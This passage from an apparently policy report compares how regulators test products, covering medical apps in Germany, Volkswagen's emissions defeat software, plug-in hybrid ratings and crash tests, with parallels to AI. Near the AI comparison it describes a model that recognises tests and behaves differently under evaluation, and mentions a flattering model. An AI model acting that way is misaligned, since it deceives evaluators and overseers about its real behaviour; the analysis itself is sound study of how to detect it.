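Much of that difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, including whether the product contained hardware. Products with both software and hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. For a typical radiology product with hardware and no earlier safety reports, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty around both estimates is much larger than the gap between them. When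 information about studies was missing, the estimated risk of recall was 1.39 times as high, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no true difference.

The two analyses cover largely the same devices, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Together they suggest that unvalidated devices are more prone to recall, but they don't establish how much more prone, or whether the lack of a clinical study is the cause. A company that pays for a clinical study may also write better software, and some faults have nothing to do with clinical validation. Lin and colleagues list a recall for a probe handle that might crack, although three quarters of the recalls they found were for software faults, such as a program that could display another patient's scans.

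Recalls are a poor measure of benefit. Manufacturers recall products that are defective or break the law. They have no reason to recall a product that works as described but makes no difference to anyone's health.

### Clinical benefit in EU device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 comes closer to requiring proof of benefit. It defines clinical benefit as a positive impact on a person's health, expressed as a meaningful and measurable outcome that matters to the patient, or a positive impact on patient management or public health. Outcomes related to diagnosis also count, so makers of diagnostic software can often use accuracy as evidence of benefit. Manufacturers must collect clinical evidence and show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The evidence may come from an equivalent device if strict conditions are met. Manufacturers must also consider alternative treatments, but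 they don't have to prove that their device is better.

Medical software that needs an outside assessor under this regulation generally also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The 2026 amendments delay this overlap until August 2028. Their narrower definition of "safety component" probably matters less for software that is a medical device in its own right. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed going further by moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most high-risk requirements would apply to them only through device law. Neither the amendments nor this proposal would remove the duty to show clinical benefit, because that duty comes from device law.

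### Listing an app in Germany

An app that meets EU device law can apply to become a *digitale Gesundheitsanwendung*, or DiGA, which a doctor can prescribe and public insurers must pay for. According to the annual report to parliament by the insurers' national association (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026), the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) has three months to assess the app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of a positive effect on care.

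That effect can be either a medical benefit, such as better health or quality of life, or a "patient-relevant improvement of structure and processes", such as patients understanding their illness better or spending less time on treatment. The patient is both the app's user and the person it affects, so benefit is much easier to define than for a triage tool that a nurse uses on a patient.

A manufacturer with convincing evidence gets a permanent listing. One without it can get a provisional listing, but only if the app's risk class is below IIb. The manufacturer then has 12 months, or at most 24, to supply the evidence, and insurers pay for the app during that time. If the manufacturer doesn't supply the evidence, BfArM is supposed to remove the app.

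| Apps listed from 2020 to the end of 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, later made permanent | 34 |
| Provisional, still on trial | 10 |
| Provisional, later removed | 16 |
| Total | 74 |

Insurers and manufacturers describe these numbers differently. GKV-Spitzenverband stresses that only 19% of the apps had proof of benefit when they were first listed, and that a fifth of the 34 that later gained a permanent listing did so with restrictions on their original scope. Meskendahl and Bachmann (2026), writing for the manufacturers' association SVDGV in *DiGA-Report 2025*, point out that 34 of the 50 completed trial periods ended in a permanent listing.

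The 16 removals are the clearest difference from 510(k). According to the insurers, these apps left the list because their manufacturers couldn't prove a benefit. Some may have worked, since a trial can fail if it is too small or the company runs out of money. But the manufacturers had to prove a benefit, and they lost their income from insurers when they couldn't.

### What the German trials proved

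*Challenges and Alternatives to Evaluation Methods and Regulation Approaches for Medical Apps* notes that German law doesn't explicitly require a randomised trial. But BfArM's president, Karl Broich, writes in a foreword to the manufacturers' report that companies with permanent listings have consistently submitted one. Windecker and colleagues found randomised trials for only 12 of 903 American AI devices. The products differ, since most of the American ones help to read images and the German ones mainly treat people, but a gap this wide suggests that companies produce the evidence a regulator asks for.

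*Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany* (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 23 approval studies available in March 2024. Every study reported a significant effect of medium to large size, but 21 had a high risk of bias in how they measured the outcome, and 15 had a high risk of bias from missing data. On average, 21.7% of participants dropped out of the app groups, compared with 11.8% of the control groups.

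Participants in app trials know whether they have the app, so if they rate their own symptoms, hope can improve the score. Kolominsky-Rabas and Dietzel (2025), in *PD19 Next Generation Methods*, examined trials of six apps for mental and neurological conditions and rated all six at high risk of bias, mainly for this reason. Most of the trials had no protocol published in advance, so nobody could check whether the manufacturer had picked the most favourable result afterwards.

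The choice of comparison matters at least as much. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) found that many evaluations used passive control groups, whose members get no comparable treatment. The invented trial below shows how much the comparison can change the result. Each group starts with 100 people with depression, and the dropout rates are close to the averages that Sippli and colleagues found.

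| | App | Waiting list | Free self-help booklet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| Improved | 39 | 22 | 33 |
| Share improved among those who stayed | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Share improved if nobody who dropped out got better | 39% | 22% | 33% |

A manufacturer that compares its app with a waiting list and ignores dropouts can report an advantage of 25 percentage points. If it compares the app with the booklet and counts dropouts as failures, the advantage is 6 points. Both figures are arithmetically correct and concern benefit to the patient, but the smaller one is more useful to an insurer deciding whether to pay several hundred euros for the app when the booklet is free.

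Manufacturers also choose which benefit to prove. *Digital Health Applications (DiGAs) on a Fast Track* found that all 35 permanently listed apps it analysed had used improved health as a main outcome. Twenty-three demonstrated only that effect, while nine also showed some improvement in structures or processes. Companies probably prefer health outcomes because questionnaires for depression or pain already exist. Patients may lose little, since they mostly want to get better, but they learn less about whether an app makes living with an illness easier.

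Making benefit the legal target therefore seems to have narrowed the gap between compliance and benefit, with the remaining gap now due to how trials are designed. This is still progress, because a weak randomised trial of whether patients improve is better evidence of user benefit than complete documentation, and outside researchers can see its weaknesses. BfArM can also correct some of these weaknesses without new legislation. According to Meskendahl and Bachmann, it published a revised guideline in December 2025 with new requirements for assessing evidence.

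Lawmakers have also tried to measure benefit after listing. From April 2027, manufacturers must regularly send BfArM data on how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are, and how they rate their own health. BfArM will publish the results, and insurers will see them when they negotiate prices. Part of the price must now depend on success. Insurers and manufacturers both oppose the scheme because they think it creates a lot of bureaucracy and provides little insight.

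They have a point, because these data come without a control group. Many people with back pain recover on their own, and their recovery could be wrongly credited to an app. Satisfaction and time spent are also the kind of proxies that misled OpenAI about its flattering model, and a manufacturer whose price depends on them will have a reason to maximize them. The data could still show when most patients abandon an app within a week.

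### Paying for apps before the proof

For the first year, the manufacturer sets the price, whether or not it has proved a benefit. The average is now €544, and prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077. The prices insurers have negotiated for 40 apps average €227 for three months. Because a negotiated price applies from the 13th month but often isn't settled until much later, insurers pay the manufacturer's higher price first and then claim the difference back. GKV-Spitzenverband puts these advances at €63 million since 2020, plus €56 million in first-year costs that insurers can't reclaim. Some manufacturers have become insolvent before repaying. The insurers' previous report, published by the Bundestag, put the unpaid claims at nearly €20 million.

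GKV-Spitzenverband wants negotiated prices from the first day and an end to provisional listing. It also objects to companies that advertise apps like consumer goods and arrange prescriptions for people who ask for them. The AOK, a large group of public insurers, made similar demands in August 2026. APOTHEKE ADHOC's *AOK fordert Verbot von Rezeptservices* reports that the AOK also wants a compulsory test period and a contribution from patients.

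Manufacturers reject the claim that they can charge whatever they like. SVDGV (2025) responded to an earlier version of the claim that price ceilings apply from the first day, under a formula the insurers negotiated and accepted. That is a fair correction, but the ceilings can't be very tight if they allow prices more than twice the negotiated average. BVMed, which represents device companies, called the insurers' conclusion about excessive prices one-sided and wanted them to consider how demanding and unclear some of the requirements are. APOTHEKE ADHOC's *DiGA* quotes Benedict Rehbein, the founder of an app company, who argues that manufacturers offer arranged prescriptions because insurers have been slow to digitise.

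Even an app with a proven effect may not be worth its price. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of mHealth applications for depression in Germany* modelled giving half of patients with depression access to an app in addition to ordinary care. Over five years, each patient gained 0.02 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life, at an extra cost of about €1,536, or roughly €77,000 per quality-adjusted life year. The listing procedure assesses whether an app has a positive effect and leaves value for money to the price negotiations.

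### Delay against ineffective treatment

Ending provisional listing would spare patients apps that turn out not to work, but it would also delay the ones that do. The figures so far allow a rough comparison. Suppose each of the 50 apps that completed a trial period reached the same number of patients during it. For every 34 patients who used an app that later earned a permanent listing, 16 used one that BfArM later removed. If *g* is what a patient gains from a good app, after allowing for its price, and *c* is what a useless one costs in money and missed treatment, early listing is worthwhile as long as

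*34g > 16c*

Waiting is therefore the better policy only if the loss from a useless app, *c*, is more than about twice the gain from a good one, *g*. This assumes that the 34 successful apps all work. If half of them don't and passed only because their trials were biased, the condition for early access becomes *17g > 33c*, and waiting is better once *c* exceeds about half of *g*. The case for early access therefore depends heavily on the quality of the trials that follow it. Weak trials also leave useless apps on the list after the trial period, so the losses continue.

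The calculation leaves out apps that nobody develops because a trial is too expensive. Meskendahl and Bachmann blame rising requirements for the small number of new listings in 2025, but nobody can count the products that companies abandoned or tell how many would have worked. Provisional listing reduces this loss by giving a small company some income while it gathers evidence. Insurers reply that their members' contributions shouldn't subsidise businesses.

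The 510(k) route avoids most of the delay, but it sets no general deadline for manufacturers to show that patients benefit. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective studies or issue clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. Such temporary clearances would resemble Germany's provisional listing, and the FDA would have to decide in advance which outcomes and comparisons count as confirmation.

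## Car emissions tests and emissions on the road

Car emissions are easier to measure than the benefits of a German health app. Instruments can measure the carbon dioxide (CO₂) leaving an exhaust pipe, whereas researchers judging the app have to estimate how patients would have fared without it. Even so, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) estimates that the official CO₂ emissions of new European cars fell by 26% between 2009 and 2020, while their emissions on the road fell by only 12%. The report comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that helped to expose Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions.

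### A fixed test in a laboratory

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority has to approve it in a process called type approval. As part of this, a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds with the car on rollers in a laboratory while instruments analyse the exhaust. Until 2017 new models followed the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which lasted about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres. The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) then gradually replaced it.

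According to the European Environment Agency (EEA), the WLTP is meant both to represent real driving and to produce results that are comparable between vehicles. These aims conflict. If every car drove a different route, a headwind or a traffic jam could affect which one appeared cleaner. A fixed cycle avoids that problem, but it also tells engineers in advance what their car will have to do at each second of the test.

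Carmakers have a lot to gain from a low result. Buyers compare official figures, and some governments base car taxes and subsidies on them. Each manufacturer must also keep the average official CO₂ emissions of its new cars below a target. A manufacturer that misses its target pays €95 for every gram over it, multiplied by the number of cars it registered that year, as the pseudonymous blogger LeRaffl explains in *Good on Paper* (2026).

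### Tolerances, tuning and defeat software

Some of the difference between laboratory and road was lawful. The old rules allowed carmakers, for example, to start the test with a fully charged battery, so that the engine did less work to recharge it, and to declare a CO₂ value up to 4% below the measured one. If three such allowances each lowered the result by 4%, a car that really emitted 150 grams per kilometre could legally score 133.

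A carmaker can also tune the car itself to the test cycle. Cars stood still for about a quarter of the old test, so a system that switched the engine off when the car stopped improved the result considerably. It saves fuel in a city too, but does little for someone who commutes by motorway.

Defeat software makes a car behave one way during a test and another way in ordinary use, which is illegal. Volkswagen used it to pass American emissions tests for nitrogen oxides, gases that harm people's lungs. Its cars ran their emissions controls fully in the laboratory and cut back on the road. AEI, an American think tank, describes the drawbacks of two such controls for diesel engines: one needs a tank of urea fluid and a pump, and the other uses up some diesel to clean the exhaust, which reduces fuel economy and performance.

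Volkswagen's customers may even have gained from this, while people living beside the road breathed the extra gases, so a survey of owner satisfaction would not have exposed the fraud.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in September 2015 that the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, nobody needs to turn the steering wheel, and the car's speed follows a published pattern. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. In ordinary driving it reduced them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

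Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the difference without seeing any code. The ICCT had commissioned them to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads, using portable instruments carried in the cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory, which made a simple fault in the exhaust system unlikely. The BMW showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road.

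Volkswagen responded with a recall, but California's regulators tested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. In September 2015, the company admitted using the software. By then it had evaded the standard for seven years, according to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*.

### "The Law of the Test"

Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, two American scholars of regulation, found an earlier version of the problem in the history of truck engines. Their article "The Law of the Test" (2017) examines performance-based regulation, which requires a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. Governments like this approach because companies can look for the cheapest method and adopt new technology without waiting for a new rule. Coglianese and Nash point out that in practice companies are required to pass a test. If the test differs from ordinary use,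 a company can comply with the law without delivering the performance legislators wanted.

In the 1990s, heavy diesel engines from American makers had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road, their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix in a way that made the engines more responsive and increased emissions, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). The EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, the agency's largest enforcement settlement at the time, according to Coglianese and Nash's summary for the Yale Journal on Regulation.

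Scholars disagree about whether the truck engine companies cheated. *Regulation by Litigation* argues that the companies had met the EPA's limits on the agency's own test, and that the EPA used the lawsuits to obtain reductions it had failed to achieve by writing rules. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* replies that the lawsuits are better understood as ordinary enforcement. The disagreement is largely about whether the law required a clean engine or only one that passed the test. American law banned devices that weaken emission controls in normal use, but when software controls the engine, it can be hard to tell an illegal device from clever tuning.

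Regulators could instead prescribe a particular catalyst or filter. That would remove the incentive to tune engines to a test, but carmakers might have to keep fitting the prescribed part long after someone invented a better one. Coglianese and Nash conclude, more modestly, that regulators should study past evasion and expect more of it.

### The gap since 2001

ICCT researchers have tracked the gap between official and real CO₂ emissions for years. Their longest series relies on Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record their mileage and the fuel they buy. For recent cars, they also use data from fuel meters, which the EU has required in new cars with combustion engines since 2021. The table shows Díaz and colleagues' figures for petrol and diesel cars, including non-plug-in hybrids.

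| Year of registration | Official test | Source of road data | Road emissions above official value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 4% |
| 2016 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 37% |
| 2018 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 30% |
| 2018 | WLTP | Drivers' records | 8% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Drivers' records | 12% |
| 2021 | WLTP | Fuel meters | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Fuel meters | 19% |

Other estimates of the peak under the old test are higher. An earlier ICCT study, reported in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, put it at 42%. The EEA once gave a range of 40–45%, according to Transport & Environment's *Gap between official and real-world CO2 up to 45%, says EEA*. The sample of drivers may explain part of the difference, because Spritmonitor mainly covers private cars, and earlier research found a gap about 8 percentage points larger for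 company cars. This could also help explain why the fuel meters show a larger gap than drivers' records.

A gap doesn't prove that carmakers exploited the test. The EEA attributed the gap to permitted flexibilities and an outdated procedure, but also to weather and driving style, which a laboratory can't fully reproduce. The growth of the gap is stronger evidence, since weather and driving style alone are unlikely to have added 33 percentage points in 15 years. Some of the growth may have come from equipment such as air conditioning, which became more common but stayed off during the old test.

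The gap also affects climate policy. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions fell by 28% and real emissions by 15%. Excluding electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by only 1%. The official figures therefore overstated the improvement in combustion cars, and nearly all the real reduction came from replacing them with electric cars.

### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on electricity from the mains or on petrol or diesel. Its official CO₂ value depends on the utility factor, the assumed share of its distance driven on electricity:

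*official CO₂ = U × CO₂ in battery mode + (1 − U) × CO₂ in engine mode*

Official emissions values for early WLTP plug-in hybrids assumed that owners would drive 70–85% of the distance on electricity, according to Ynet's *Plug-in hybrids pollute 3.5 times more than reported, study reveals*. Many owners charge their cars far too rarely to reach that share.

The assumed share of distance driven on electricity, *U*, rises with the car's electric range, so a carmaker can lower the official value by fitting a larger battery. Suppose a hybrid emits nothing in battery mode and 150 grams per kilometre in engine mode. If a larger battery raises *U* from 70% to 85%, the official value halves from 45 grams per kilometre to 22.5. But if the owner still drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, the car emits an average of 105 grams per kilometre with either battery.

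Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more CO2 than their official values, and that the gap rose to 323% for 2022 and 401% for 2023. The newest data come from the European Environment Agency's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026). Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* uses them to put hybrids registered in 2024 at 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the test. Compared with 2023, road emissions rose by 5% while the official value fell by about 15%. Transport & Environment campaigns for electric cars, but the road figures come from fuel meters in 220,000 vehicles.

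The low official values save carmakers a lot of money. For example, a company might register a million cars, 100,000 of them plug-in hybrids, and exactly meet its target. If the law counted each hybrid at 145 grams instead of 24 and left the target unchanged, the company's average would rise by 12.1 grams and it would owe about €1.15 billion.

Plug-in hybrids still emit less than conventional cars on average, and could emit much less. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study by the European Commission's research centre, estimates that petrol plug-in hybrids emit 131 grams of CO2 per kilometre and conventional petrol cars emit 166. It found that the share of electric driving explained most of the variation between hybrids, so a driver who charges every night may come close to the official value.

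### From the test value to the fuel bill

Burning a litre of petrol releases nearly the same amount of CO₂ every time, so a car's CO₂ test value also predicts its fuel use. Dividing a petrol car's grams per kilometre by 22.78 gives its litres per 100 kilometres. The table shows this conversion for average cars registered in 2021, using data from the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024). It assumes 15,000 kilometres a year and a petrol price of €1.70 a litre.

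| | Petrol car, test | Petrol car, road | Plug-in hybrid, test | Plug-in hybrid, road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂, grams per kilometre | 145 | 180 | 40 | 136 |
| Litres per 100 kilometres | 6.38 | 7.89 | 1.76 | 5.97 |
| Litres per year | 957 | 1,184 | 264 | 896 |
| Petrol bill per year | €1,627 | €2,012 | €449 | €1,522 |

The petrol car's owner pays €385 a year more than the test value implies. This figure is probably a little high for a typical car, because the Commission's first batch of data contained too many heavy cars. With the 19% gap in the later meter data, the extra cost would be €309.

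The hybrid's owner spends €1,074 more on petrol than expected but buys less electricity. Transport & Environment's *Smoke screen* estimates the hidden cost of fuelling and charging an average plug-in hybrid at about €500 a year.

The official figures can also mislead someone choosing between the two cars. Based on those figures, the hybrid would save €1,178 a year in petrol, but the real saving is €490, before subtracting the cost of electricity. The gap between test and road emissions also varies by manufacturer, so the official figures may not even rank cars correctly. Díaz and colleagues found average gaps for combustion cars ranging from 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat. Two cars that both score 6 litres per 100 kilometres could therefore use 6.5 and 7.6 on the road.

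### Whether the repairs worked

The new laboratory cycle, the WLTP, is longer and faster than the old test and takes account of optional extras, according to The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024). For cars registered in 2018, it reduced the gap between test and road figures, as measured from drivers' records, from 30% to 8%. The ICCT had predicted that the gap would halve but warned that new loopholes could let it grow again, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). The gap has since grown by about 4 percentage points, though drivers' records suggest it levelled off in 2024. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, has found a similar divergence for electric cars, whose energy use on the road is rising while their test values fall slightly.

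The EU added a nitrogen oxide test that uses portable instruments on public roads, much like the test that exposed Volkswagen. A car can't easily recognise such a test, because the driver steers, brakes and meets traffic as usual. Diesel cars approved under this test have generally emitted far less nitrogen oxide in traffic than earlier ones.

Road limits usually allow a margin over the laboratory limit, because conditions vary and portable instruments are less precise. A generous margin can undo much of the benefit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* criticised an American proposal that would have let trucks emit 1.5 times the laboratory limit on the road, and warned that several such allowances could combine to make a strict limit lenient in practice.

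The EU chose to track CO₂ emissions on the road with fuel meters, which record a car's lifetime distance and fuel use. Garages or inspectors read the meters if the owner consents, although some cars send the data directly to the manufacturer. Since 29 November 2026, new models approved under the latest emissions rules have had to transmit the data wirelessly. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset covers 9.0 million cars.

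When the ICCT published an earlier estimate of the gap based on drivers' records, the carmakers' association ACEA objected that such data were "not fully representative" and that only the meters counted as an official source, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The meters have since shown a larger gap than drivers' records do. Measuring the gap hasn't closed it, because manufacturers' targets still depend on laboratory values. The Commission has to assess by the end of 2026 whether it could adjust each manufacturer's results for the gap from 2030.

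The hybrid assumption shows how hard it can be to act on good data. The EU lowered the utility factor in 2025 and planned to lower it again on 29 November 2026. In a letter of 2 March, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), carmakers and suppliers asked the Commission to cancel the second cut. The day before it was due, the Commission proposed postponing it to 2030 for hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres.

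Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the Commission supports the freeze because it would give manufacturers time to invest in better hybrids and encourage longer electric ranges. From 2030, the Commission would regularly update the factor using road data. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and LeRaffl reports that a committee is due to vote on 8 December.

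A longer range lets owners drive more trips on electricity, but the formula already gives manufacturers credit for range, and the freeze would preserve that credit even if owners charged their cars no more often. The Commission could have encouraged longer ranges and still used the meter data by crediting long-range hybrids with the share of electric driving their owners actually achieve.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

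A developer who knows the questions in a public AI benchmark can tune a model to them, much as a carmaker can tune a car to a known driving cycle. AI providers that follow EN 18286 have more freedom than carmakers because they can design their own tests and choose the pass marks. An authority could run the equivalent of a road test on a triage tool by picking 500 recent patients from hospitals that use it and asking doctors which of them had been urgent. The provider would not know in advance which patients the authority would pick.

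An AI system could also behave differently when someone tests it. A provider could program its tool to recognise a test laboratory's file format, as Volkswagen's software detected a steering wheel that never moved. A language model might also learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use during training without anyone intending it, perhaps because test questions are tidier than real ones. Investigators would find this harder to prove than Volkswagen's fraud, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no engineer wrote by hand. They could still compare the model's behaviour inside and outside the test, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars.

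Plug-in hybrids may be a closer parallel than Volkswagen for most AI products, because a test result can be misleading without any deception. The hybrids' official emissions values were too low mainly because people didn't charge the cars as often as the rules assumed. An AI provider may similarly assume that staff will check every result. The triage tool in the earlier example flags 45 of 50 urgent patients, but if tired nurses act on only 60% of those flags, the tool gets a doctor to only 27 of the 50. To detect this, a regulator would need to observe the nurses as well as test the tool.

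The comparison fails on measurement. A car's CO₂ emissions can be calculated from a fuel meter reading, because the chemistry of burning petrol doesn't change. The logs that the AI Act requires can show which patients the triage tool flagged, but not whether an unflagged patient was having a heart attack. Someone has to follow up the unflagged patients to find out, and doctors may disagree about which cases were urgent.

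A car that burns less fuel saves its driver money and emits less CO₂, so the same meter can inform both the driver and the regulator. But nurses' and patients' interests conflict over the triage tool's threshold, so no single measurement would serve everyone. A regulator would have to decide how to weigh those interests before it could say which setting performed better.

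## Vehicle safety rules, crash ratings and automated driving

Fixed legal requirements have worked much better for crash protection than for emissions. Carmakers can prepare for either kind of test, but a seat belt that holds a dummy in the laboratory will usually hold a person on the road, and a carmaker gains nothing by weakening it after the test. Private organisations also rate cars against standards above the legal minimum. Regulators have started to rely less on fixed tests for self-driving cars.

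### Who certifies a car

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces federal standards for brakes, seat belts, airbags and other equipment. The first standards date from the mid-1960s, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply and can then sell them without waiting for approval. NHTSA can buy and test cars, investigate defects and order recalls. In Europe, cars need type approval for safety as well as emissions. Countries that use this system under a 1958 UN agreement recognise one another's approvals (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

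Type approval can catch a weak seat belt mounting before anyone buys the car. Self-certification gets new designs to buyers sooner, but NHTSA may not find a failure until thousands of people are driving the car. Both systems have a compliance target. The mounting must withstand a set force, and a carmaker that fits a much stronger one gets no extra credit.

American law requires these standards to be objective because companies certify their own cars and need to know what NHTSA would count as a pass. A standard that sets a minimum force is clearly objective, but one that requires a car to "drive carefully" would be objective only if someone also defined how to measure careful driving.

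### Lives saved and who saved them

NHTSA most recently estimated that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million injuries between 1968 and 2019, Collision Repair Magazine reports. An earlier study for the agency, Kahane's *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (2015), estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012, more than 330,000 of them by seat belts, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

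These numbers are calculated, because nobody can count deaths that didn't happen. Since 1975, NHTSA has used data from real crashes to estimate how much each technology reduces the risk of death. Kahane combined those estimates with records of actual deaths to work out how many people would have died in cars without the technologies. The invented figures below show how the calculation works.

| Equipment | Reduction in risk | Deaths |
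|---|---|---|
| Belts and airbags | Airbags cut the remaining risk by 10% | 4,950 |
| Belts only | Belts cut the risk by 45% | 5,500 |
| Neither | – | 10,000 |

The agency observes only the 4,950 deaths. Dividing by 0.9 gives 5,500, the number of people who would have died without airbags. Dividing again by 0.55 gives 10,000, the number who would have died without belts either. Belts and airbags together therefore saved 5,050 people.

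Federal standards alone don't account for all the lives saved. Kahane's count starts in 1960, before the first of those standards, so it must include lives saved by equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. A standard can require a belt in every car, but many Americans started wearing belts only after states made it compulsory, beginning with New York in 1984. Some of the credit for belts therefore belongs to state legislators, the police and public campaigns.

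Isolating the effect of the standards requires knowing what carmakers would have sold without them. If 40% of the people saved in the example would have had and used the same equipment anyway, the standards saved 3,030 people instead of 5,050. The true share is unknown and probably differs a lot between technologies.

NHTSA puts the benefits of the standards from 1968 to 2019 at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion. The standards would have been worth having even if they deserved credit for only a tenth of the benefits and were responsible for all of the costs. In the terms of the earlier worked example, a unit of audited effort was worth so much that displacing some other work hardly mattered. NHTSA also checked how its standards affected road deaths, whereas New York City has never been required to find out whether its bias audits helped applicants.

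### Ratings above the legal minimum

A buyer choosing between two new cars learns little from knowing that both comply with the law. Crash ratings are meant to show which one protects people better. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each of several tests. Euro NCAP, whose members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, awards up to five stars. Neither organisation can stop a carmaker from selling a bad car, but a low rating can reduce the car's sales. Unlike the definition of quality in the draft of EN 18286, these ratings also make quality a matter of degree.

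Better-rated cars seem to protect people better in real crashes. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (2002), Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared the injuries in one car with those in the other in two-car collisions, which removes much of the variation in crash severity. They found cars with three or four stars about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. In *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (2011), Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in driver's-side impacts than drivers of cars rated poor.

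In the second study, IIHS was evaluating its own test, and careful people may prefer well-rated cars. But both studies measured what happened after a crash, so careful driving can't explain the whole difference. It is harder to say how much the ratings led carmakers to improve their cars, since new cars tend to improve in many ways at once.

A rating can also mislead a buyer who compares cars of different sizes. In a test against a fixed barrier at 50 kilometres an hour, a small car and a large one each lose 50 kilometres an hour. But if a 1,000-kilogram car and a 2,000-kilogram car, each travelling at 50, collide head-on and stay locked together, the light car's speed changes by 67 kilometres an hour and the heavy one's by only 33. Two cars with the same frontal rating would give their occupants very different chances of escaping injury. The large car's extra weight protects its own occupants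 but makes the crash worse for the people in the small car.

### The passenger's side

In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which only a quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier, as it might hit a tree or the corner of another car. Regulators had no such test, and Green Car Reports notes that many manufacturers were unprepared for it. Of 13 small SUVs that IIHS tested early on, 11 were rated marginal or poor. One of them, the 2013 Toyota RAV4, was rated poor even though it had good ratings in all the older tests. Carmakers quickly changed their designs, and the RAV4 was rated good after a redesign for 2015, according to Torque News.

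IIHS then tested whether passengers had benefited too, by crashing the passenger side of seven small SUVs at 40 miles an hour. All seven had a good rating on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) and Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* give the results.

| Small SUV | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
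| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

Of the compact crossovers tested, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked structurally different on the two sides, and the barrier pushed furthest into their passenger compartments, according to TFLcar's *Hyundai Tucson only compact crossover to pass IIHS passenger small overlap test* (2016). But the Forester looked symmetrical and still did no better than the Rogue, so an inspector who compared its two sides by eye would have missed its weakness.

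These carmakers did protect drivers better, so they hadn't cheated. The driver's side was a sensible place to start because many cars on the road have no front passenger. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to protect the driver first, since the person who chooses a car usually drives it. Passengers were probably no worse off than before the 2012 test, so neglecting their side was mainly an omission. It still mattered, because more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and a parent who saw a "good" rating would have assumed that it applied to both front seats.

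IIHS responded in 2017 by introducing a passenger-side test. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs were rated good in a later round. These weren't all the same models as in 2016, so the rounds aren't a strict before-and-after comparison, but carmakers evidently strengthened the passenger side once IIHS tested it.

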